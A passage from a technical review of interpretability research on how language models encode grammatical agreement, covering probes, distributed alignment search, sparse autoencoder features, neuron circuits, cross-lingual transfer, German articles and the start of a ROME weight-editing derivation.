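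Ravfogel and colleagues also checked for some side effects and found that the intervention made no significant difference on sentences without an attractor, where the clause boundary shouldn't matter. Altering random sets of eight directions caused only small changes that didn't fit the predictions. A classifier could detect relative clauses in every layer, but altering that information had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

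BERT uses clause boundaries to predict a verb's form, but editing its representation of them is a fairly weak way to change that form. Even in layer 7, the correct form kept most of the probability on average. The edit is also larger than a simple reflection, which would move an activation at position 1 on the wrong side of a probe's decision boundary to −1. The edit moves it to −4. These eight directions come from probes, so they may not be the ones that best control the verb.

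### Learning a direction from its effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by their effect on the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network follows, such as "store the subject's number, then use it to choose the verb". The search then looks for a part of the activations that behaves like the stored number:

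1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Run the model on two prompts, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", and save the activation vector from each.
3. Rotate both vectors with the same rotation, which starts out random. Each coordinate is now a mixture of neurons.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the first vector with those of the second. Rotate the result back and let the model finish the first prompt.
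5. Compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts, which here is "are". Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the predicted output becomes more likely, without changing the model's weights.
6. Repeat this on many pairs, then test the rotation on new ones.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

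Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the inputs are false and true, and an experimenter wants to change only the first one. Copying in h₁ from a run where both inputs are true gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the neurons back gives one coordinate for each input. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the other run and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output becomes "true". Someone who tested only h₁ might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent its first input separately.

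The same thing happens in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They then looked for two intermediate results in the network, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". With the best rotation, the network gave the predicted answer after 100% of swaps. It did so after 60% of swaps with the best groups of neurons found by search, and after 73% with the neurons closest to the learned directions. The search tried only windows of neighbouring neurons, so a better set may exist, but the directions were easier to find.

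In the original method, the experimenter chooses k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with a learned mask, much like the one De Cao and colleagues used to select neurons.

#### How much of the effect comes from the search?

For grammatical number, one dimension may be enough. With a as a direction of length 1, and h and h* as the activations on the two prompts, the swap is

h′ = h + [(h* − h) · a] a

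In the CausalGym benchmark, Arora and colleagues compared ways to choose a on 29 grammatical tasks, including agreement. For each layer and position, they used 400 examples to find a direction and 100 to test it. They also set a control task, in which the method had to make the model output "dog" for one type of prompt and "give" for the other. A language model has no reason to contain a mechanism for this, so success on the control task comes from the flexibility of the search. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. These are the results for pythia-1b, where the effect is the change in the log ratio of the two possible next words:

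| How the direction is chosen | Effect | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has about three times the effect of the probe, but the probe is more selective. This holds for every Pythia model tested with 160 million parameters or more. DAS even had an effect in a version of pythia-1b that had not yet learned anything. Geiger and colleagues saw a similar problem in random networks, though only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

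DAS is therefore good at finding a direction that changes the verb, but it gives weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Researchers disagree more broadly about how often such subspaces are misleading. A sensible precaution is to compare the learned direction with the difference between the average singular and plural activations, which is computed without searching over the model's outputs.

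### Learned features

Both of these methods require researchers to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce. To intervene on a feature, researchers choose a new strength, multiply the change in strength by vᵢ, and add the result to the activation.

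In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to rank features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, then measured how much of the behaviour the top-ranked sets accounted for. About 100 features and error terms in Pythia, and 500 in Gemma, accounted for most of the models' preference for the correct verb form. With neurons, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Removing a few features was enough to destroy agreement, whereas they had to remove hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same.

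This makes features look far better than neurons, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the "neurons" were coordinates of each component's output, not MLP neurons in the sense used here. Second, the feature circuits could include error terms, and each error term is an entire vector that may contain anything the dictionary missed. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues note that error terms can't be compared fairly with single neurons, and also report results without them.

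Features are attractive mainly because people can understand them more easily than neurons. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's features as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues could use features to describe two ways of matching the verb to its subject. In one, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of a phrase or clause help move this information to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track whether the noun is singular or plural. However, to keep these circuits small enough to read, Marks and colleagues chose versions with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

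#### Is singular just the absence of plural?

Solinsky and Pakhomov used features to study how models represent number. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m's components and on the embeddings of Pythia-70m, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer.

They looked for features whose strengths barely overlap between singular and plural nouns. Then they took pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number and, in one sentence of each pair, set one feature to the strength it has in the other. To measure the effect, they compared the log probabilities of singular and plural forms across 367 verbs, giving more weight to likely verbs. An intervention scores lower if it also changes which verbs are likely or whether a verb comes next.

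They report each effect as a share of the difference between the two sentences, which makes it a version of sufficiency. The table shows the strongest feature in each model, which marks plural nouns in all three:

| Model | Words before the verb | Plural feature lowered on a plural noun | Plural feature raised on a singular noun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | The secretaries near the cars | 63% | 26% |
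| Pythia-70m | The athlete that the managers like | 64% | 21% |
| Pythia-70m | The athlete that the managers | 74% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B | The secretaries near the cars | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | The athlete that the managers like | 56% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | The athlete that the managers | 110% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The secretaries near the cars | 33% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The athlete that the managers like | 46% | 69% |
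| Llama 3.1 8B | The athlete that the managers | 88% | 96% |

In the rows that end in "managers", that noun is the verb's subject, so the intervention is on it. A value above 100% means the model favoured singular verbs more with the altered sentence than with the real singular sentence.

Of the 15 embedding features that had a large enough effect in these experiments, 14 mark plural nouns and one marks singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mark number only when it is plural and treat singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system. They found a similar default at the verb. In Pythia-70m, a plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing a feature that otherwise promotes singular verbs. Other features directly promote plural verbs, but they matter less.

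The scarcity of singular features suggests that the model treats singular as the default, but the autoencoder itself could cause the scarcity. Its training discourages negative feature strengths and favours descriptions that use few features. If singular nouns are more common, the description with the fewest features puts "singular" into the constant b and adds a feature only for plurals, even if the model treats the two symmetrically. The ten subject neurons in pythia-1b that detect plurals are better evidence, because Yao and colleagues found them without an autoencoder. At the verb, though, that model has separate neurons for singular and plural, so the default may apply mainly to nouns.

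The difference between the last two columns is weaker evidence. If a plural feature were all that distinguished plural from singular, raising it should work as well as lowering it. In Llama, raising it works better. Pythia's results could instead mean that a noun must have several plural features before the model treats it as plural. Losing one feature would then be enough to stop the model from treating the noun as plural, but gaining one wouldn't be enough to make it do so. This would explain why, for "The athlete that the managers like", the effects of lowering the eight plural features separately add up to 360%, while the effects of raising them separately add up to 79%.

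#### Where the dictionaries fall short

Having eight features for one property is also a practical problem, because an intervention on only one of them would work better for some nouns than for others. One of Pythia's plural features is strongest for people, such as "children" and "workers", another for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third for words to do with art, religion and learning. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found pairs of features with almost identical effects, and they suspect that the autoencoder split single features in two.

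In some parts of the model, the dictionaries didn't help. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which tokens it attends to. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed features one at a time from the query of a head that carries grammatical number to the verb. Removal weakened the connection by more than half for about 11.0% of the features and 11.6% of random directions. They gave up on using features to explain which tokens that head attends to.

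### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons by measuring them in the wrong place. Marks and colleagues measured coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which combines contributions from all the MLP's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead measured the neurons' own activations.

They tested both on the same kinds of agreement sentences, using Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Neurons still did slightly worse than sparse autoencoder features with integrated gradients, but relevance patching closed the gap and produced the near-perfect circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier. Arora and colleagues found the same advantage over output coordinates in Gemma 2 9B and in Gemma 2 2B, which Marks and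 colleagues had also used.

This is partly because a single neuron's output vector usually has nonzero values in all the output coordinates, so one active neuron slightly changes thousands of coordinates. An experimenter who can only choose among coordinates has to include many of them to capture what one neuron does.

Arora and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that the nonlinearity treats the neurons' own coordinates differently from any rotated version of them. For example, if two neurons receive inputs of 1 and −1, a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

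Multiplying by the output vectors doesn't favour any particular set of coordinates. If someone rotated the MLP's output and applied the opposite rotation wherever later layers read it, the model's predictions would stay the same, but every output coordinate would mean something different. Researchers say that the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this makes training more likely to align useful distinctions with individual neurons. It doesn't limit each neuron to one function.

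When they looked more closely at one agreement circuit in Llama, they found some neurons clearly connected to grammatical number, such as neuron 4140 in layer 17, which responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to describe. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 has positive activations at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative ones on plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English. Neuron 11158 in the same layer has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Setting such a neuron to zero would remove both kinds of response, so a small circuit doesn't guarantee few side effects.

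Still, one neuron can sometimes change a specific behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested Llama on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", by scaling neuron 8079 in layer 23.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another option is to train a different kind of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on one simple task. The remaining circuits were small, and many of their neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts.

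Sparse weights are appealing for minimal changes because a neuron with few connections has few ways to cause side effects. But sparser weights made the models less capable for their size, and the approach mostly helps explain new models, not the ones people already use.

Critics also argue that these circuits may be unfaithful, meaning they don't work the same way as the full model. Pruning searches for any small part of the network that can do the task when the rest is fixed at its average activation. Suppose the full model closes a quotation by finding the opening mark, but a few of its connections can predict the right mark from the previous word. If the test sentences are simple enough, pruning could keep those connections and discard the mechanism the full model uses. The resulting circuit would be small, easy to understand and accurate on the test. A better check is to ablate the circuit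 in the full model, and to see whether the circuit and the intact model make the same mistakes on unusual inputs.

### Choosing a unit for a minimal change

All these interventions come to much the same thing inside a model. Changing an MLP neuron, a direction or a feature adds some vector to the residual stream, either immediately or when the component writes its output. The choice of unit mainly determines which vectors are available:

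| Unit | Vector that the change adds | What researchers need first | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP neuron | A multiple of the neuron's output vector | Only the model and a way to rank its neurons | The neuron may have other jobs |
| Direction found by DAS | A multiple of any vector | A named property and pairs of prompts | The search may find an effect that the model doesn't normally use |
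| Sparse autoencoder feature | A multiple of a vector in the dictionary | An autoencoder for each layer of interest | The dictionary may split the property or miss part of it |
| Neuron in a weight-sparse model | A multiple of the neuron's output vector, which has few connections | A specially trained model | The model is less capable for its size |

"One direction" is a less strict description of a small change than "one neuron". A model has a fixed set of neurons, so finding one that flips the verb is informative in itself. The possible directions are unlimited, so a search over them is much more likely to find one that works.

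For agreement, where the property is known and minimal pairs are easy to write, a direction is usually the simplest way to flip the verb. Features are more useful when researchers don't know in advance which property matters. Neurons are part of the model itself, so there is no dictionary to train and no error term to explain. Neuron interventions are also the easiest to make permanent, because halving a neuron's output weights has exactly the same effect on every prompt as halving its activation.

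## Do the same components serve other constructions and other languages?

English has several kinds of agreement. A verb agrees with its subject ("the keys are"), a determiner with its noun ("these keys"), and a reflexive pronoun with the word it refers to ("the girls saw themselves"), which linguists call anaphor agreement. A model that uses the same components for all three probably has a general agreement mechanism, while the grammar of one that uses separate components may be a collection of local patterns, each learned from its own examples. The same question arises across languages. The answer affects how narrow an intervention can be, because changing a shared component to turn "are" into "is" could also turn "these" into "this", or change verbs in Spanish.

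### Comparing lists and transferring changes

One way to check whether two constructions share components is to rank the components separately for each construction, keep the top few from each ranking, and count how many are on both lists. If each list were a random 1% of the units, the lists would share about 1% of their entries. The other way is to find an intervention that works for one construction and try it on the other.

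These tests can disagree. Suppose that making a noun plural raises four units by 5, 4, 3 and 1 in English, and raises the same units by 3, 1, 4 and 5 in Russian. The two units that rise most are the first and second in English and the fourth and third in Russian, so the top-two lists share no units, although the top-four lists are identical. Regardless of list length, a change along the English direction also moves the activations 71% as far along the Russian direction.

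The overlap between two lists can also exaggerate how many agreement units they share, since some units may appear on both only because they respond to anything unexpected.

### Three kinds of agreement in English

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared lists of units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they recorded every unit's absolute activation at the last token of each sentence and used a t-test to compare the grammatical sentences with the ungrammatical ones. They kept the 1% of units with the highest scores.

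The list of units found for each phenomenon is consistent across different sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's sentences in half and made a list from each half. The two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% when the lists were made from grammatical sentences with arbitrary labels.

To test whether the units matter, the team selected them using half of the sentence pairs and set them to zero. They then measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, so the DeepSeek results are weak evidence about which units that model needs. With mean ablation, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected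 units and 5.8 for random ones. But this version set every unit to the same overall average instead of its own average, and that value could be unusual for many of them.

The next table shows how many units two phenomena have in common, on average:

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With the rest of grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
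| Subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor | 23% | 15% | 6% |

Agreement phenomena share more of their units with each other than phenomena within BLiMP's other categories do. Two phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, share only 2% of their units, slightly less than they share with phenomena from other categories. The results therefore support a shared agreement mechanism, but only a partly shared one, since even two kinds of subject-verb agreement have fewer than half of their units in common.

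Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with agreement. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentence grammatical. The units that responded most to this substitution had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, close to the 15% overlap between anaphor agreement and the other two kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap with the rest of grammar. The method also selects units by their response at the end of a sentence, after the verb has appeared, so these units may respond to an error without helping to choose the verb. The ablations don't settle this, because they removed all the units selected for each phenomenon, not just the shared ones.

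#### How much the threshold matters

The team repeated the analysis with shorter and longer lists:

| | Top 0.5% | Top 1% | Top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Two subject-verb phenomena | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Two anaphor phenomena | 22% | 23% | 36% |
| A subject-verb phenomenon and one from another category | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Two quantifier phenomena | 1% | 2% | 7% |
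| Accuracy lost by ablating the list | 5.3 points | 7.6 points | 15.2 points |
| Accuracy lost by ablating random units | 1.0 point | 1.7 points | 12.7 points |

The three kinds of agreement have the most internal overlap at every threshold, but the amount of overlap varies with the threshold. For subject-verb agreement, the percentage of shared units rises as the lists get longer, while its ratio to the chance level falls from about 80 with the shortest lists to 9 with the longest. The quantifier figure more than triples between the last two columns, mostly because longer lists share more units by chance. At 5%, ablating the selected units also does only slightly more damage than ablating random ones, so the longest lists are the least informative about which units a phenomenon depends on.

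### Sharing beyond agreement

The type of component matters as well as the length of the list. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) patched attention heads and MLP layers instead of comparing lists of units. They studied sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked" and leaves a gap after the verb. In Pythia 1B, information about the gap reached the end of the sentence through a few heads, mainly two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. The same heads mattered in all seven constructions tested, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared".

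They found no such common mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a context like a negation or a question. The most important heads and MLP layers differed between the eight contexts they tried. One model can therefore have a shared mechanism for one part of grammar and several separate ones for another.

In the 67-phenomenon study, two filler-gap phenomena (the linguistic term for sentences with such gaps) shared only 13% of their units. The two results are compatible, although they come from different sentences and mostly different models. A few heads could carry the same information in every construction, while the units that respond at the end of the sentence could depend on the rest of the sentence.

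#### Neurons that many rules depend on

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found neurons that affect many constructions at once. A neuron's pre-activation is the number it computes before applying its nonlinear function. Older functions turned every negative pre-activation into zero, but the smooth ones in most current models leave a small negative output. Researchers often ignore these outputs and describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly.

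Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the", and for most of the input pairs it separates best, both pre-activations are negative but one is much lower. The team set the selected neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

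For comparison, they made the same change to the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, using enough of them to make the model equally bad at predicting ordinary text. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The table shows accuracy on a test of subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words like "any", where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% changed | Comparison neurons changed |
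| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

Changing the selected neurons lowered scores on the broader BLiMP benchmark by only 2 to 5 points. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, it lowered Llama's average score by about 4 points, while changing the comparison neurons lowered it by 11. So in Llama the selected neurons matter more than the comparison neurons for grammar but less for knowledge and reasoning. The contrast is weaker in Qwen, where changing the selected neurons lowered scores more than changing the comparison neurons did, both on grammar and on four of the eight tests.

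These neurons are shared between constructions, but they don't seem to be an agreement mechanism. In Llama, the change did the most harm in the first few layers, and the words that became hardest to predict were determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation. The neurons probably help to distinguish small grammatical words, which almost every rule of syntax depends on, so they would be a poor choice for changing one verb.

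Later components seem to be more specialised. In the 67-phenomenon study, no unit was in the top 1% for every phenomenon, though one in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of them. When the team searched the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately, the units for subject-verb agreement were mostly in the final layers.

### Early evidence from multilingual models

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) carried out the first causal study of agreement neurons across several languages, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They applied Finlayson and colleagues' method of patching single neurons to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested two multilingual models, the autoregressive model XGLM, which predicts the next word, and the masked model multilingual BERT, which fills in hidden words. They also tested a separate BERT-style model for each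 language.

In every language, the pattern of effects across the layers depended on whether the verb came right after the subject, as Finlayson and colleagues had found in English. The patterns for different languages were more alike within a multilingual model than between the single-language models. Different neurons can produce similar patterns, so Mueller and colleagues also compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each construction and language.

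Within English, the lists of neurons for different agreement constructions overlapped substantially. They included almost none of the neurons that mattered for frequent word pairs, such as "police officer", or for plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". The agreement neurons were therefore not just responding to words that often occur together.

The overlap was much lower between languages. In XGLM it was still significantly above chance for every pair of constructions, but it was no higher for the same construction in two languages than for different constructions. This suggests that the few shared neurons have a general role in agreement. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages weren't significant. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right may encourage an autoregressive model to share more, but they tested only one multilingual model of each type,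 and XGLM was about five times as large.

A list of 30 neurons is also very short and can miss many that matter. It covers 0.3% of the neurons in multilingual BERT and 0.1% of those in XGLM, counting each coordinate of each layer's output as a neuron. In another experiment, Mueller and colleagues patched more and more neurons at once, starting with the strongest. When the subject was next to the verb, the effect typically peaked at 5% to 20% of the neurons, then fell as they added neurons that weakly favoured the wrong verb. With a relative clause in between, the effect in XGLM kept growing until they had patched almost all of the neurons.

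In multilingual BERT, the weak opposing neurons nearly cancelled the strong ones. In sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs, patching the best subset of neurons multiplied the ratio of the two verb probabilities by an average of about 340, while patching every neuron hardly changed the ratio. An average of ratios can depend on a few extreme sentences, but the result suggests that a model can contain many neurons sensitive to agreement and still only weakly prefer the correct verb.

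### Using a direction from one language in another

Transfer experiments have found more sharing than comparisons of neuron lists have. As described earlier, the main attention head for agreement in Gemma 2B is the same in English and Spanish, and its English number direction also switches Spanish verbs between singular and plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using 50 English sentences, then added it to or subtracted it from the head's output on Spanish sentences like "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"). Apart from the verbs, the most likely next words mostly stayed the same.

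This is good evidence that both languages use a common number signal, but the intervention was not small, because the added vector was as large as the head's own output. The components that turn the signal into a word are less fully shared. The last layer's MLP contributed more to the choice of verb in Spanish than in English, and some of the neurons involved were not specific to English.

#### Fifteen languages

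In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested transfer among 15 languages. They used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and three constructions:

| Construction | English example | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb number | The man / The men near the cabinet → is / are | 12 |
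| Gender of a pronoun | James / Mary lied because → he / she | 13 |
| Object gap | I know that / what she saw → the / . | 7 |

In each language, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a single direction at each layer and position in the sentence. They then swapped values along that direction between two sentences in another language, without further training. If the direction encodes grammatical number in both languages, swapping along the direction learned from English "is" and "are" should also switch the model's prediction between Italian "è" and "sono".

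A direction learned in one language usually transferred to another, in all four models and for all three constructions. This transfer was significantly stronger than in two controls. The first applied the direction to a different construction. The second kept the sentences but replaced the possible next words with arbitrary ones, to check whether a direction learned from "is" and "are" would also shift the model's prediction between "dog" and "give".

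The arbitrary-word control shows that the directions don't change predictions indiscriminately. It is easier to pass than the CausalGym control described earlier, in which DAS learns a new direction specifically to produce "dog" and "give". Here the direction only has to avoid an effect it was never trained to have, so the control doesn't measure how much DAS can achieve through its flexible search. The transfer to other languages is better evidence against overfitting, because DAS never saw those languages when it learned the direction.

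A third control used different but grammatical words, such as "has" and "have". The number directions also passed this test, with transfer to other languages significantly above both other controls. For the object gap, transfer was higher than with arbitrary words, but mostly not significantly. This matters because Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS gave unstable results on test sentences with new vocabulary, while ordinary activation patching gave consistent ones.

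#### Which languages share most

Boguraev and colleagues found stronger transfer between languages with similar syntax, as measured with a database of features such as word order. This held at all nine sentence positions they tested. Shared language family predicted transfer less reliably. Some languages were "hubs" that transferred well in both directions, and these tended to be the languages most similar to the rest of the sample.

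The reason is uncertain because languages with similar syntax also share more cognates and more tokens, and the sample was too small to separate these factors. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data has little effect. In the one model they could check, the correlation between the amount of training data and being a hub was only about 0.2 for verb number and object gaps, but 0.72 for pronoun gender. With 7 to 13 languages per construction, none of these correlations is very informative.

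Lists of units show a similar gradient. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared Gemma's units for subject-verb number agreement across languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of these units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, the correlation between syntactic similarity and overlap was 0.46.

Russian and English shared 10% of their units for agreement more broadly, about twice the overlap between Russian agreement and the rest of English grammar. Chinese and English shared only 2%, mainly from Chinese classifiers, which are words that go between a number and a noun and must match the noun. The units for Chinese pronouns overlapped with the English agreement units at about the chance rate of 1%.

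Attention heads fit the same pattern. Gidi and colleagues measured the effect of patching each head in 29 languages, then correlated the resulting maps between languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had more similar maps than languages whose verbs don't. English was in between, but closer to the first group when the verb needed its "-s" ending. The maps were more alike when the score was the difference between the logits of two verb forms instead of the logit of the correct form alone, so the measured amount of sharing depends partly on the choice of score.

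The study by Gidi and colleagues has two limitations. They ignored the sign of each head's effect, so a head that supports agreement in one language and opposes it in another counts as similar in both. They also prompted for a conjugation directly, in the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense", and models may solve such an exercise differently from how they choose verbs in ordinary text.

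For number agreement, there is stronger evidence that languages share a signal than that they share a set of neurons. The direction found in English also works in Spanish, and one-dimensional interventions transfer between many pairs of languages. But most of the top-ranked neurons or units are specific to one language, both in XGLM and in the comparison of English with Russian and Chinese. Languages can share a signal without sharing most of their top-ranked neurons, as in the example with four units. Most of the languages in the transfer experiments are European, so these results don't establish a signal common to all languages.

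### Rules or memorised patterns in German

A shared component doesn't necessarily implement a rule. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, investigated this with the German words for "the", which depend on the noun's gender and its grammatical role, or case:

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
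| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

The German article "der" is used for the masculine nominative, feminine dative and feminine genitive, which seem unrelated. A model could compute the gender and case and then look up the article, or it could memorise which contexts require "der".

Drechsel and colleagues calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to prefer a different article in one cell of the table. They trained a small network to summarise these changes as a single direction in weight space. They also trained it on the other cells, where the correct change was zero. If the model follows a rule, a change from "der" to "die" should affect only the trained cell or spread in a grammatically sensible way, such as from masculine to feminine in every case. If the model has memorised associations with the word "der", the change should spread to unrelated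 uses of "der".

The evidence from GermanBERT is mixed. One direction was meant to replace "der" with "die" for feminine nouns in the genitive, as if the case were accusative. It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points there, by 1.40 in the feminine dative, and by 0.66 in the masculine nominative, where neither the gender nor the case matches. On sentences chosen to contain few clues to gender or case, the increase was only 0.18 points. These effects are small partly because each change was limited to a strength that preserved at least 99% of the model's score on general text.

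The directions also changed many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that each direction changed most. Among directions that swapped the same two articles in different cells, the best-matching pair shared between 75% and 90% of these weights, averaged over six models. In a control group with different articles, the best-matching pair shared 39%. These figures are maximums, so typical pairs in both groups may share less.

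Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. But a model that followed the rule perfectly would still have to produce "der" for three combinations of gender and case, and it could use the same components each time. A weight change that made those components produce "die" would affect all three uses, even if the model had worked out the gender and case correctly. The training examples that called for no change should discourage this, but evidently didn't prevent all of it. The spillover is therefore good evidence that different uses of "der" share components, and weaker evidence that the model has no rule.

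Llama, the largest model tested, with 3.2 billion parameters, was the only one without the clearest form of spillover. This could mean that larger models memorise less. However, Llama processes text from left to right and would normally have to predict the article before the noun appears. The team therefore added a small classifier that could use the whole sentence, and this may have affected the result.

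A sharper test would intervene on the noun's gender instead of on the article. If the model follows a rule, changing a noun from masculine to feminine should turn nominative "der" and accusative "den" into "die", and dative "dem" and genitive "des" into "der".

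## How are weights changed minimally?

Spillover like that between the different uses of "der" is typical of weight edits, because an edited weight stays changed for every prompt. An editing method therefore has to specify both what should change and what should stay the same.

### An MLP layer as a memory

Most editing methods change the output weights of MLP layers, because researchers often think of these layers as key-value memories. In Geva and colleagues' 2021 version of this idea, each neuron is one entry, with its input weights vᵢ as the key and its output weights wᵢ as the value. The more closely the residual stream matches the key, the more strongly the neuron activates, and the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. For example, a neuron whose key matches plural nouns could have a value that promotes "are".

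Meng and colleagues instead treat the layer's whole list of activations as a single key. Let k be this list, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. The value is then the layer's output:

v = Wk

This is the sum of neuron contributions described earlier, written as a matrix product. On this view, a fact doesn't need its own neuron. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) activate the same two neurons, but a suitable W can map them to unrelated values.

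The two views suggest different minimal edits. If each neuron is an entry, a small edit changes the output weights of only a few neurons. If the whole pattern of activations is the key, a small edit changes the value for one pattern and disturbs the values for other patterns as little as possible, even if it adjusts every weight in the matrix.

### ROME: a new value for one key

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) alongside causal tracing. Suppose they want a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The method has three steps:

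1. Choose the key k\*. Run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" after different random beginnings, and average the activations at the subject's last token.
2. Choose the new value v\*. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A KL penalty keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*.

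The first two steps only measure and replace activations. The third makes the change permanent, and it has an exact solution.

#### The derivation

Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values. Assume that W already fits them as well as possible, in that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

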